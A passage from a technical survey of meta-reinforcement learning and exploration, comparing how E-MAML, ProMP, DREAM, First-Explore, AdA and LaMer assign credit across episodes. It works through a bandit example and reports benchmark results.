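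The test counted only the last two of the five episodes, which is close to what E-RL² learns to maximize, whereas RL² learns to maximize the reward of all five. RL² would therefore have been at some disadvantage even if its training had worked perfectly. An agent that stays with one goal could be acting sensibly under the cumulative objective, if searching for others means risking the death squares, or it could be stuck with a poor policy that more or better training would have improved. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The random choice of settings also complicates the comparison, because a method that tolerates bad settings can get a higher average even if another method is better at its best.

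The evidence for E-MAML's extra term is mixed. In Krazy World, it sped up learning and made exploration more thorough but barely raised the final score. In the mazes, E-MAML also reached a higher final score than MAML.

### Whether the extra term teaches exploration

Stadie and colleagues gave E-MAML its name because they expected the second term to make the agent explore more, but they said it was still an open question whether this interpretation was valid. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) took up the question in *ProMP* and analysed how gradient-based methods assign credit to pre-update behaviour.

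The work on E-MAML began with an oversight in the original MAML program. MAML's objective, as Finn and colleagues wrote it, depends on how the agent gathers its data, so the full gradient contains a term for the pre-update episodes. But the program used automatic differentiation, software that computes gradients from a formula, and the formula in the code gave correct first derivatives but incorrect second derivatives. This error removed the whole term. In the general credit formula, pre-update actions therefore got no credit from either run. They changed only because the first term adjusts the same weights.

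When Rothfuss and colleagues worked out the missing term, it differed from the one in E-MAML. It has the same factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$, but the credit for a pre-update episode is

$$C(\bar\tau)=\alpha\,\big(R(\bar\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big)^{\top}\big(R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the inner gradient step. The first bracket is the push that this episode gave to the weights during adaptation. The second is the direction in which a push would have raised the post-update return. Their dot product is large and positive when the episode pushed hard in a useful direction, and negative when it pushed the wrong way. E-MAML's credit is simply $R(\tau)$, however much or little the episode contributed to the adaptation.

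This matters because agents usually collect a batch of pre-update episodes and take one gradient step on all of them. Suppose only one of an agent's 20 runs reaches a goal and the other 19 earn nothing. The successful run alone determines the gradient step, since the step weights each run by its return. If the adapted agent then does well, E-MAML gives all 20 runs the same credit, while the dot product credits only the successful one. Rothfuss and colleagues conclude that E-MAML's signal is noisier and less effective. It also follows from the formula that the dot product gives no credit to a run that earned nothing, even if the run showed that one part of the world is empty, because a plain policy gradient step can't use that information.

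They tested the difference in a small two-dimensional world. The goal was in one of four corners, the agent received reward only when it was close to the goal, and it could take three gradient steps. MAML did not learn to explore well and failed the task. E-MAML learned to explore along long, random paths, and it slightly missed the target after adapting. With their own estimator, based on the dot product, the agent visited each of the four corner regions in a consistent pattern and then went to the goal. So E-MAML's extra term teaches an agent to gather data, but it can't distinguish which actions were useful.

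MAML and E-MAML gave comparable results on six simulated locomotion tasks, such as running forwards or backwards. Rothfuss and colleagues take this as further evidence that E-MAML's credit assignment is ineffective. But the tasks may be a poor test of exploration, since an agent can use the reward for almost any movement to learn which way to run. Stadie and colleagues had complained that an agent can learn half-cheetah, one of the standard running tasks, in a few gradient steps.

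Neither form of credit is clearly right in theory. Beck and colleagues explain that leaving out the extra terms biases the gradient, but that the noise in the unbiased estimate often does more harm than this bias. The estimators based on the dot product are also biased, but their noise depends more favourably on the number of pre-update episodes than that of the unbiased estimate, so they can balance bias and noise better. Rothfuss and colleagues' approximation drops a noisy part of the second derivative. Without it, the standard deviation of the gradients was 60% higher on average, and the agents learned more slowly.

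Even when credit is assigned accurately, MAML and E-MAML still face the difficulty of turning an explorer into an exploiter within one or a few gradient steps. *MAME* (Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara, 2019) gives the example of goals placed at random along a semicircle, with reward only near the goal. The best first run sweeps the whole area, and the best second run heads straight for the goal. Small steps may not be enough to change one policy into the other, and large steps can make training unstable. *MAME* therefore trains a separate exploration policy, which still gets its credit from the performance of the adapted exploitation policy. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of earlier methods on standard benchmarks. This is less of a problem for a recurrent network, which can switch from exploring to exploiting when its hidden state reflects that the exploring episodes are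 over.

### What the agent can lose in the free episodes

Leaving out early reward suits problems in which only final performance matters. According to Beck and colleagues, a free exploration period makes an agent take more risks, which wastes training resources when the risks go wrong. An agent that loses nothing by failing can try a door that is probably locked, or step onto an unfamiliar square that may kill it.

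Nothing in a later-episodes-only objective limits the size of the loss. If the damage from forcing the doors rose from 8 points to 800, the robot's credit for that choice would still be 20. Training also doesn't favour the less harmful of two equally informative actions. A robot that maps the building without damage and one that maps it equally well while breaking the windows both get a credit of 18. The only indirect limit is that a loss may reduce later reward. In Krazy World, a death ends the episode, so the agent learns less from that episode, but the objective does not penalize the death itself.

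A small weight on the early reward is enough to change this. If the first day's reward has weight $v$, forcing the doors gets a credit of $20-8v$ and mapping gets $18+4v$, so mapping gets more credit whenever $v$ is above 1/6. The weight needed depends on the rewards, so a designer can't choose it safely in advance without knowing how much reward early mistakes can lose.

Losses during training are harmless if the training runs in a simulator, but the trained agent also explores when it is put to use, in the way that training reinforced. Beck and colleagues describe a robot chef that trains in many simulated kitchens and then has to adapt to a customer's own, where any action could cause damage. If its training left out the reward of the first three episodes, it would spend its first three episodes in the customer's kitchen gathering information with no regard for breakages. That may be acceptable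 if the customer can provide a practice kitchen, but it is unacceptable if those episodes are already real work.

The number of free episodes is also hard to choose. If the robot has two free days and finishes its map on the first, it has no incentive to collect objects on the second. If it has one free day but the building takes two days to map, it has to finish exploring on a day when reward counts.

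Removing rewards also leaves training with less to learn from. In Stadie and colleagues' tests, the update ignored the rewards from three of the five episodes. Early in training, the agent rarely succeeds in the last two, so most updates contain almost no information about which behaviour was better. Beck and colleagues likewise note that setting rewards to zero in E-RL² makes the reward signal sparser. They add that it may still help when frequent, immediate rewards keep an agent from exploring for a larger reward later. Krazy World fits that description, because the first goal square gives its reward at once and the others only after a further search.

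## Why rewarding exploration may not teach it

Training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most credit under its objective, because it improves an agent in small steps and each step depends on what the agent currently does. If exploring a little more lowers the agent's reward at its current skill level, training will make it explore less, even when an agent that explored well would earn far more. This can happen under the cumulative objective of RL² and under E-RL², which leaves out the reward from the exploring episodes.

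An agent's only evidence that exploring was worthwhile is the reward it earns later by using what it found. Early in training it can't yet use information, so even a very informative episode leads to a low reward, and the update makes such episodes rarer. But the agent needs informative episodes to learn how to use information. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef, for example, benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

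### A bandit with ten pulls

Suppose an agent has ten pulls on a bandit with three arms. One arm always pays 0.6. Of the other two, one always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A single pull of either unknown arm settles the question. Under a cumulative objective without a discount, three ways of playing compare as follows:

| Behaviour | First pull | Other nine pulls | Total |
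|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the 0.6 arm every time | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Try an unknown arm, then always pull the arm that pays 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Try an unknown arm, then choose among the three at random | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The best policy explores. An untrained agent that explores will play more like the last row, and it would do better never to explore.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent tries an unknown arm on the first pull; otherwise it pulls the 0.6 arm all ten times. After trying an unknown arm, it uses what it learned with probability $q$ on each later pull, and with probability $1-q$ it picks an arm at random, which pays $8/15$ on average. The expected total is

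$$J(p,q)=6(1-p)+p\left[0.5+9\left(q+\tfrac{8}{15}(1-q)\right)\right]=6+p\,(4.2\,q-0.7)$$

and its two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=4.2\,q-0.7\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=4.2\,p$$

Exploring more raises the total only if $q$ is above 1/6, so below that, each update lowers $p$. The second slope is proportional to $p$, so the less the agent explores, the more slowly it learns to exploit. An agent that never explores and has $q$ below 1/6 is at a local optimum, because no small change to its behaviour raises its total above 6.

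Whether training succeeds therefore depends on whether $q$ reaches 1/6 before $p$ falls to almost nothing. A real network doesn't have separate settings for $p$ and $q$, but it faces the same difficulty. If it explores in one trial out of a hundred, the other 99 teach it nothing about using what exploration finds.

Changing how the objective counts reward helps little here. With a thousand pulls instead of ten, the threshold for $q$ falls only from 1/6 to about 1/7, because choosing at random earns less reward per pull than the 0.6 arm however long the trial lasts. Setting the reward of the first pull to zero, as E-RL² would, also lowers the threshold to 1/7. The first pull loses only 0.1 on average, and the rest of the loss comes from the nine badly chosen pulls that follow.

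The agent's behaviour when it fails to use its information matters much more. If it falls back on the 0.6 arm instead of choosing at random, exploring and then continuing to play earns $5.9+3.6q$, and the threshold for $q$ drops to 1/36.

In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, this bandit has an incentive to explore, since 9.5 is more than 6. Training can still unintentionally hide that incentive from the agent, much as per-episode credit is designed to do.

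### DREAM: learning to exploit without exploring

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, avoids this circular dependence by giving the agent the information it needs while it learns to exploit. Each training environment has a label, such as a serial number for each kitchen in a factory that trains robot chefs. The agent can see the label during training but not afterwards.

One half of the training teaches exploitation. A network called the encoder turns the label $\mu$ into a code $z$, and the exploitation policy chooses its actions from the current state and the code. Training adjusts both to maximize

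$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu)$$

where $V(z;\mu)$ is the expected return in environment $\mu$ for a policy that receives the code $z$. The mutual information $I(z;\mu)$ measures how much the code reveals about the label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The first term favours codes that help the agent earn reward, and the second strips out everything else. A robot that searches numbered buildings would learn where the objects tend to lie in building 17, and its code for that building would leave out the colour of the walls.

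The other half trains a separate exploration policy to find out the code. A second network, the decoder, estimates the code from what the agent has observed so far. Each exploring step earns

$$r_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})-c$$

averaged over the codes that the encoder gives for this environment. Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the exploration up to step $t$, $q$ is the decoder's probability for the code, and $c$ is a small charge for each step. A step earns reward if it makes the correct code look more likely. In a new environment without a label, the agent explores for one episode, the decoder turns its observations into a code, and the exploitation policy acts on that code. To prepare it for this, Liu and colleagues use the decoder's code in every other training episode.

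In the ten-pull bandit, the code needs to record only which unknown arm pays 1. The exploitation policy can learn to pull that arm without any exploration. Once the decoder can interpret a payout, the exploration policy earns $\log 2 - c \approx 0.69 - c$ for pulling an unknown arm and $-c$ for pulling the 0.6 arm. How well the agent exploits no longer affects these rewards.

DREAM rewards its exploration policy during the exploration episode for finding information that the other half of training has already linked to reward in later episodes. The policy gets no direct credit for that later reward. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for a later episode even though the update to its exploration policy counts reward from only one episode.

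### What Liu and colleagues proved

Methods older than DREAM also used separate objectives for exploring, but Liu and colleagues show that these earlier objectives led to the wrong behaviour even with unlimited training. Some rewarded an agent for learning to predict everything about its environment, useful or not. DREAM's objectives are consistent, meaning that the policies that maximize them also earn the highest possible return.

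The proof first shows that, at the optimum, the exploitation policy earns the maximum return in every training environment when it receives the encoder's codes. It then shows that the optimal exploration policy gathers as much information about the code as possible. With enough information, the decoder produces the same distribution of codes as the encoder, so the exploitation policy does as well without the label as with it.

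This result assumes that the networks are flexible enough, that the exploring episode is long enough, and that the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent can visit every part of it often enough to learn what matters in a single episode. According to Liu and colleagues, the last assumption is unnecessary if the agent has several exploring episodes. The proof also concerns only the return of the exploiting episodes, so it does not cover cases where exploring loses more reward than it later adds.

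Consistency concerns the optimum, and an end-to-end method such as RL² can also represent the optimal policy. To compare how quickly the methods learn, Liu and colleagues analysed a problem small enough for a table of values to replace the neural networks. Each episode has $H$ steps with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions. Exactly one sequence of actions in the exploring episode reveals the label. Each of the $|\mathcal{M}|$ environments then rewards exactly one sequence in the exploiting episode, and $|\mathcal{M}|=|\mathcal{A}|^H$. If the agent acts at random while it learns, the expected number of samples before its learned exploration is certain to stay optimal is

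- at most of order $|\mathcal{A}|^{H}\log|\mathcal{A}|^{H}$ for DREAM
- at least of order $|\mathcal{A}|^{2H}\,|\mathcal{M}|\log|\mathcal{A}|^{H}$ for RL².

RL² has to sample both the revealing sequence and the rewarded sequence in the same trial, for every environment. DREAM's decoder learns how useful the revealing sequence is as soon as the agent has tried it once, whatever happens in the next episode. With eight actions, one step and eight environments, RL² needs about 64 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

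This overstates the saving for the whole task because it counts only the samples needed to learn to explore. DREAM's exploitation policy still has to find the rewarded sequence for each label, which by the same kind of counting takes on the order of $|\mathcal{M}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^{H}\log|\mathcal{M}|$ samples. The overall saving is therefore closer to a factor of $|\mathcal{A}|^{H}$, or eight in this case. A table also can't transfer anything from one environment to another, whereas a neural network might.

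### Buses, kitchens and a sign

Liu and colleagues built their own benchmarks because in the standard ones an agent can explore well by trying different ways of exploiting. Each trial had one exploration episode followed by one exploitation episode, and only reward from the second counted. E-RL² trains for the same goal, so a mismatch between its objective and the benchmark could not explain a failure.

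In a grid world, four coloured buses led to places near four possible goals, and their destinations changed between environments. One version added useless grey buses. DREAM ignored them and rode three of the coloured buses, which was enough to infer where the fourth went. Without the penalty on the code, it wasted its exploring episode on grey buses. In another version, a map revealed every destination, and DREAM went to the map. E-RL² earned no more than an agent that did not explore.

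The second grid world was a kitchen with three fridges whose contents varied, where the agent had to put two ingredients into a pot in the right order. DREAM checked each fridge and achieved near-optimal returns, both in the training kitchens and in a new one. This was a small test of generalization, since Liu and colleagues held out only one of the 64 possible kitchens. E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time, and its returns were 3.8 times lower.

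In the last task, the agent saw images of a three-dimensional room and had to collect an object of a certain colour. A sign behind a barrier named the colour. The right object gave a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. DREAM was the only method that learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The end-to-end methods never read it and learned to avoid every object, which earned them a reward close to 0.

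These results are good evidence that an agent can fail to learn exploration even when it can explore without penalty. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to require exploration that differs from exploitation, and they averaged over only three training runs. Labels alone did not solve the problem either, since IMPORT, an end-to-end method that also received them, got stuck on the bus tasks as well.

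DREAM needs to see the same training environments repeatedly because its exploitation policy has to learn what each label stands for. If every trial took place in a new building, the labels would carry no usable information. Liu and colleagues found that the labels can be imperfect, though. DREAM still reached the optimal return when they gave each environment in the map task three different labels and chose one at random for each trial.

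### First-Explore: two policies and no labels

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, study the same problem under the cumulative objective. They expect training to fail in tasks where exploring means giving up immediate reward and leads to more reward later only if the agent then exploits reliably. The ten-pull bandit is such a task. In their account, the failure starts because an agent with random initial weights can't exploit reliably.

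Their method needs no labels. First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit; the two share a transformer and differ only in its last layer. The training alternates between them:

1. The exploring policy plays an episode, which joins the record of the exploring episodes before it in the trial.
2. The exploiting policy reads this record and plays one episode of its own, which does not join the record.
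3. If this exploiting episode matches or beats the best one so far, the program trains a copy of the exploiting policy to imitate it.
4. If it beats the best one so far, the program also trains a copy of the exploring policy to imitate the exploring episode that came just before.

The copies periodically replace the policies that act. The exploring policy is trained on reward from the next exploiting episode, and its own reward has no effect. When the exploiting policy plays badly, the program doesn't imitate the exploring episode, but it doesn't push the exploring policy away from what it did either. The signal is still mostly noise while the exploiting policy is poor, so First-Explore weakens the circular dependence without removing it. Norman and Clune acknowledge that DREAM gains sample efficiency by avoiding the problem altogether.

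Pairing each exploring episode with an exploiting one also improves credit assignment. E-RL² gives every exploring episode in a trial the same credit for later success. In First-Explore, the third exploring episode earns credit only if the exploiting episode after it does better than the earlier exploiting episodes.

Norman and Clune use the total reward of a trial only after training. For trials of $n$ episodes, they test each possible number $k$ of exploring episodes, followed by $n-k$ exploiting episodes, on new environments. They then keep the $k$ with the highest average total reward, which requires no retraining. The method can therefore weigh the benefit of exploring against the reward lost by exploring once the agent can exploit, when the comparison is fair.

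### Three tasks that punish exploring

In Norman and Clune's bandit, the agent had 100 pulls on ten arms. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and each of the others had a mean reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of those nine has a mean reward of about 1.5 on average, so it is worth finding, but an untried arm gives 0 on average, less than the first arm. In the control version, the first arm also gave 0, so trying another arm instead did not lower the expected immediate reward.

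The second task, Dark Treasure Rooms, was a nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects. The agent could see only its own coordinates, and it had ten episodes of nine steps each. Each object's value was drawn uniformly from between −4 and 2, so a first visit to an object loses 1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, worth 1 on average, so an agent that returns only to good objects gains an average of 1/3 per object explored in each later episode. It needs more than three later episodes to make up for the first visit, and at most nine remain, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent exploits correctly more than a third of the time. In the control version, all values lay between 0 and 2.

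The third task was a maze with three visible goals. Each goal gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and only the first goal the agent reached in an episode counted. Perfect play earns at most 0.64 over the trial. The maze had no control version.

The table gives the average total reward per trial. VariBAD appeared earlier as a successor to RL². HyperX adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and shrinks that bonus to zero during training.

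| Method | Bandit | Bandit, control | Treasure rooms | Treasure rooms, control | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

When the bandit's first arm gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, RL² earned less than half as much, although the change only adds available reward. In four of five training runs on this version, it learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of exactly 50. In the treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still, and in the maze they turned on the spot in all five runs. First-Explore scored about the same on both bandits. In the treasure rooms, it explored for two episodes and earned more than 1.78, the most possible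 with one episode of exploration followed by exploitation.

Longer training did not help. RL² and VariBAD settled at almost zero in the treasure rooms very early in training, and HyperX ended at about the same score when Norman and Clune trained it for ten times as long. The failure also appeared when exploring sacrificed less reward. With object values between about −2.8 and 2, an agent needs only a little more than one return visit to recover the reward it loses by exploring, yet the same three methods earned between 0.4 and 0.8 while First-Explore earned 4.4.

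First-Explore differs from RL² in its training rule as well as in separating the two policies, and it beat the other meta-learning methods on both control tasks. RL²'s drop from the control bandit to the other bandit is better evidence than the comparison between the two methods, since the main change is the payout of one arm. The treasure rooms show the same pattern, although their totals are not directly comparable because the control version offers much more reward. For the maze, the only evidence for the explanation is the agents' behaviour. Norman and Clune did not test E-RL², so their experiments don't show how much of the improvement would come from ignoring the early reward.

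Training under a cumulative objective can teach exploration even when exploring means giving up reward. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the informative arm first, although that arm gave less reward on average than the others. One possible reason is that their bandit had no safe arm to settle on. An agent looking for the arm that gave a reward of 5 had to keep trying different arms, so it kept collecting data from which it could learn what the informative arm was for.

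First-Explore trains its exploring policy only to help the next exploiting episode, but choosing the most informative episode each time may not produce the most informative series. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who explores a plain for four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but it forces the explorer to cross old ground on later days. Norman and Clune suggest crediting exploration with a weighted sum of the reward from all later exploiting episodes. As in E-RL², training also doesn't penalise the exploring policy for any damage it does, and they propose adding a safety penalty.

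### Whether AdA gave up reward to explore

DeepMind trained AdA at a far larger scale, also crediting it with the reward from all its attempts at a task. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA would struggle to give up reward because, they write, its developers noted that it always maximized the return of the current episode. The AdA paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, has evidence only for a narrower claim.

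AdA could see how many attempts it would get. The researchers compared its first-attempt scores when it had one attempt and when it had eight, and found them almost the same across the held-out tasks. If AdA had given up reward in the first attempt to learn something for the other seven, it should have scored lower on that attempt when it had eight. It also matched the agent trained only on single attempts, so it probably made no such sacrifice, at least on average.

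The comparison covers only the first attempt, so it doesn't show that AdA maximized its return in every episode. It also doesn't show that AdA failed to explore. The researchers saw it try different combinations of objects in its early attempts, and in these tasks trying combinations is also how an agent finds reward.

Norman and Clune offer two explanations for the matching scores. The best policy for these tasks may not involve giving up any reward, or the training may have discouraged doing so, because AdA learned from the reward of every attempt and used a discount factor below 1. The circular dependence is a third possibility. Deciding between them would require testing AdA on tasks where the best policy is known to involve giving up reward, which they left outside the scope of their paper.

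AdA's training relied on a curriculum that automatically selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. One version admitted a task only if the agent's scores on it varied and differed enough from those of an agent that did nothing. Both versions the researchers tried worked much better than picking tasks at random. Norman and Clune expect curricula to help with exploration too. The agent would first learn to exploit what it finds by chance, then learn to explore a little better, and so on as the tasks get harder. But this works only if the early tasks don't penalize exploring, because an agent that has learned to avoid exploring will keep avoiding it on harder tasks.

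### Starting from a pretrained language model

Norman and Clune's account begins with an agent that has random weights. Language models usually start reinforcement learning after pretraining, and may already be able to use information in their context. If the context shows that the second arm gave a reward of 1 and the first gave 0.6, a capable model will probably choose the second arm without further training. In the ten-pull bandit, $q$ would then start above 1/6, and the first updates would favour exploring. The failure should therefore be less common in such models, but neither paper tested this. Norman and Clune used a GPT-2-style transformer, but started it from random weights.

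Pretraining may not be enough when the sacrifice is larger. If the safe arm paid 0.9 instead of 0.6, the best policy would still explore, since it would earn 9.5 on average and the safe arm would earn 9. But with random choices as the fallback, the threshold for $q$ would rise from 1/6 to about 0.85. A model that used its information correctly on four pulls out of five would earn more by never exploring, so training would push it to stop exploring. In longer tasks, using a lesson from an earlier attempt can take many correct steps, so a model may understand the lesson and still not use it reliably.

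The model also has to try the unknown option sometimes. Suppose it can exploit perfectly, but pretraining has left it so inclined towards the safe arm that it explores in one trial out of a thousand. A batch of 100 trials then has only about a 10% chance of containing any exploration, so the model can't learn from most batches that exploring leads to more reward. Pretraining could equally have the opposite effect, if the model has picked up the habit of trying things out from human text.

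Norman and Clune's paired tasks would be a good way to test whether the circular dependence is the cause. A researcher could measure how often a language model explores and how reliably it uses what it finds, then train that same model separately on two versions of a task, one where exploring requires giving up reward and one where it doesn't. If it is the cause, training should fail mainly where the model starts below the task's threshold, and a model that starts well above it should learn to explore in both versions.

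## Discounted credit across episodes in language-model agents: LaMer and MAGE

Before training, the model that Jiang and colleagues used for LaMer (December 2025) did not make good use of its own past attempts. They tested the model, Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them back. It solved 12.9% of the puzzles within three attempts, and 12.1% when it also wrote a reflection on each failure before trying again, a technique called Reflexion. Training therefore had to teach the model to use its reflections as well as to explore.

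The starting conditions were still better than in Norman and Clune's bandit, because an ordinary attempt to solve a Sokoban puzzle also produces information for the next attempt. The model could therefore begin to learn from experience without giving up any reward.

### Three attempts with a reflection in between

A LaMer trial gives the model up to three attempts at one task, each from the same starting state, and ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failed attempt, the program shows the model what it did, along with a message that the task is not complete. It then prompts the model to find its mistakes and write a reflection that ends with a short plan for a new attempt.

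The credit for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$C_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g^{(m)}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the cross-episode discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the program multiplies a later episode's return for each episode of delay. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.6 by default. An action in the first attempt then gets full credit for that attempt's return, 0.6 of the second's and 0.36 of the third's.

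LaMer applies a separate discount to the steps within each attempt and restarts it with each new one, so the weight of the next attempt doesn't depend on how long the current one lasts. RL² used a single discount across episodes, so long episodes could remove the incentive to prepare for later ones.

The reflection is also an action, so training can make a given reflection more or less likely. It earns no reward when the model writes it, so an objective that stopped at the end of each attempt would give it no credit. Jiang and colleagues train it on later reward, which the main text of their paper defines as the reward of the next episode and the appendix as that of "the subsequent episodes". A first reflection that proposes using the second attempt for another test and solving the task on the third earns credit only under the appendix's version.

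This credit depends on whether the next attempts succeed, and it does not directly reward an accurate account of what went wrong. In one reflection that Jiang and colleagues print, a trained model playing MineSweeper wrote that it should open a cell because it touches no open cell, but the next sentence of the plan places that cell next to an open one. Training can reinforce such a reflection if the attempts that follow it go well.

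### What the discount factor rewards

Suppose an agent can approach a task in two ways. With option A, it tries to solve the task at once and succeeds with probability 0.3 on every attempt. With option B, it spends the first attempt probing, which never solves the task, and then succeeds with probability 0.8 on each later attempt. Counting a success as 1 and writing $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, the expected credits for the choice are

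$$V_A=0.3+0.7\cdot 0.3\,\gamma+0.7^2\cdot 0.3\,\gamma^2\qquad\qquad V_B=0.8\,\gamma+0.2\cdot 0.8\,\gamma^2$$

The factors 0.7 and 0.2 appear because the agent reaches a later attempt only if it has failed before.

| $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ | Option A: try at once | Option B: probe first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| 0.6 | 0.479 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.960 |

Training favours probing first when the discount factor is 0.6 and attempting the task at once when it is 0.4. The two options tie at about 0.50. With two attempts instead of three, they would tie at 0.51. The difference is small because a trial ends at the first success, so probing can lead to reward only once.

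If trials did not stop at success, preparation could raise reward in every later episode, but the discount would still limit the total. At a discount of 0.6, the weights of all later episodes add up to less than 1.5, however many there are. A preparatory action that brings the same gain in every later episode therefore earns more credit than its alternative only if that gain is more than two thirds of the reward given up in the current episode.

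The rule of stopping at success also gives LaMer's objective a simple meaning. Let $P_k$ be the probability that the agent solves the task within $k$ attempts. The probability that its first success comes on attempt 2 is $P_2-P_1$, and so on, which gives

$$V=P_1+\gamma(P_2-P_1)+\gamma^2(P_3-P_2)=(1-\gamma)P_1+\gamma(1-\gamma)P_2+\gamma^2P_3$$

apart from the discount within attempts. With $\gamma=1$, only $P_3$ matters, and the agent loses nothing by failing twice as long as it succeeds in the end. At 0.6, the three weights are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, so success on the first attempt still counts for more than either of the others.

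The update gives an action in the third attempt full credit for that attempt's reward, although the objective discounts that reward to 0.36. Policy gradient methods commonly drop this outer discount factor. Doing so doesn't change which of two actions in the same attempt gets more credit, and it keeps the training signal for later attempts from being much weaker than for the first.

### Results on three tasks

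Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 6×6 Sokoban boards with two boxes, 6×6 MineSweeper boards with three mines, and Webshop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product matching a description. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure earned 0. Their strongest baseline was GiGPO, a per-episode method that estimates an action's advantage by comparing it with other actions from the same state. LaMer also uses GiGPO for its outer loop, so the two differ in how they organize attempts and assign credit. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two and three attempts.

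| Task | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. The paper's abstract swaps the last two gains, giving 14% for MineSweeper and 19% for Webshop, and Jiang and colleagues repeat the error on their project page.

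The per-episode baseline gains almost nothing from extra attempts. When its first attempt at a MineSweeper board fails, its second succeeds 6% of the time, against 40% for LaMer. On Webshop the rates are about 5% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues sampled many runs of each model on the same tasks and found that the baseline had become nearly deterministic. The untrained model's runs varied most, and LaMer's fell in between. An agent that repeats the same moves will repeat its failures, though variety alone is not enough, since the untrained model almost always failed.

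On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer scored 7.9 and 5.6 points below the GiGPO baseline on the first attempt, as one would expect if the agent had learned to give up some immediate reward for information. On MineSweeper, the combined objective, which weights the three attempts by 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, is 60.4 for LaMer and 53.8 for GiGPO, so the exchange was worthwhile by LaMer's own measure. But LaMer's lower first-attempt scores may also come from less training on first attempts, which made up only 8 of its 24 episodes per task in each update, compared with all 24 for GiGPO.

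With a second model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban boards on the first attempt, compared with 5.9% for GiGPO. Two more attempts raised its score only to 20.3%, and most of its lead was already present on the first attempt. On MineSweeper, LaMer also led on the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1%, and then gained another 18 points. Training on repeated attempts can apparently also improve a single attempt, possibly because it gives the model more successful runs to learn from.

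### Separating credit from memory

Like RL², LaMer adds both memory and credit across episodes to ordinary training. To isolate the effect of this credit, an experiment would have to keep the memory and set $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero.

Jiang and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. They did not test zero, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from credit across episodes. As a control, they gave the agent trained with GiGPO access to its earlier attempts and reflections at test time. The table gives success within three attempts.

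| Training | Memory at test time | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, no memory | No | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, no memory | Yes | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| Memory, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0$ | Yes | not run | not run | not run |
| LaMer: memory, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$ | Yes | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Memory at test time added 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on MineSweeper but lowered the Webshop result by 1.2. The remaining gains of 8 to 15 points come from training with memory and crediting across attempts, in unknown proportions. These two effects are harder to separate because setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0$ would also remove the credit that reflections earn. A researcher could run one version that leaves reflections untrained and another that still trains them on the next attempt's reward.

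The runs with different discount factors are some evidence that credit matters, since the memory was the same in all of them. On MineSweeper, the agent solved the most boards within three attempts when the factor was 0.9, so giving later reward more weight helped. On Sokoban and Webshop, intermediate values such as 0.6 were best. This is a little surprising, because with a factor of 1 the objective is success within three attempts, which is what the test measured. If training found the best policy for each objective, the score should rise with the factor. Instead, it fell at higher factors on these two tasks, which suggests that the outer loop was limiting performance. One plausible reason is noise, since the credit for a first-attempt action includes the outcomes of two later attempts, which the action mostly did little to determine.

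What the agent carried between attempts mattered at least as much as the discount:

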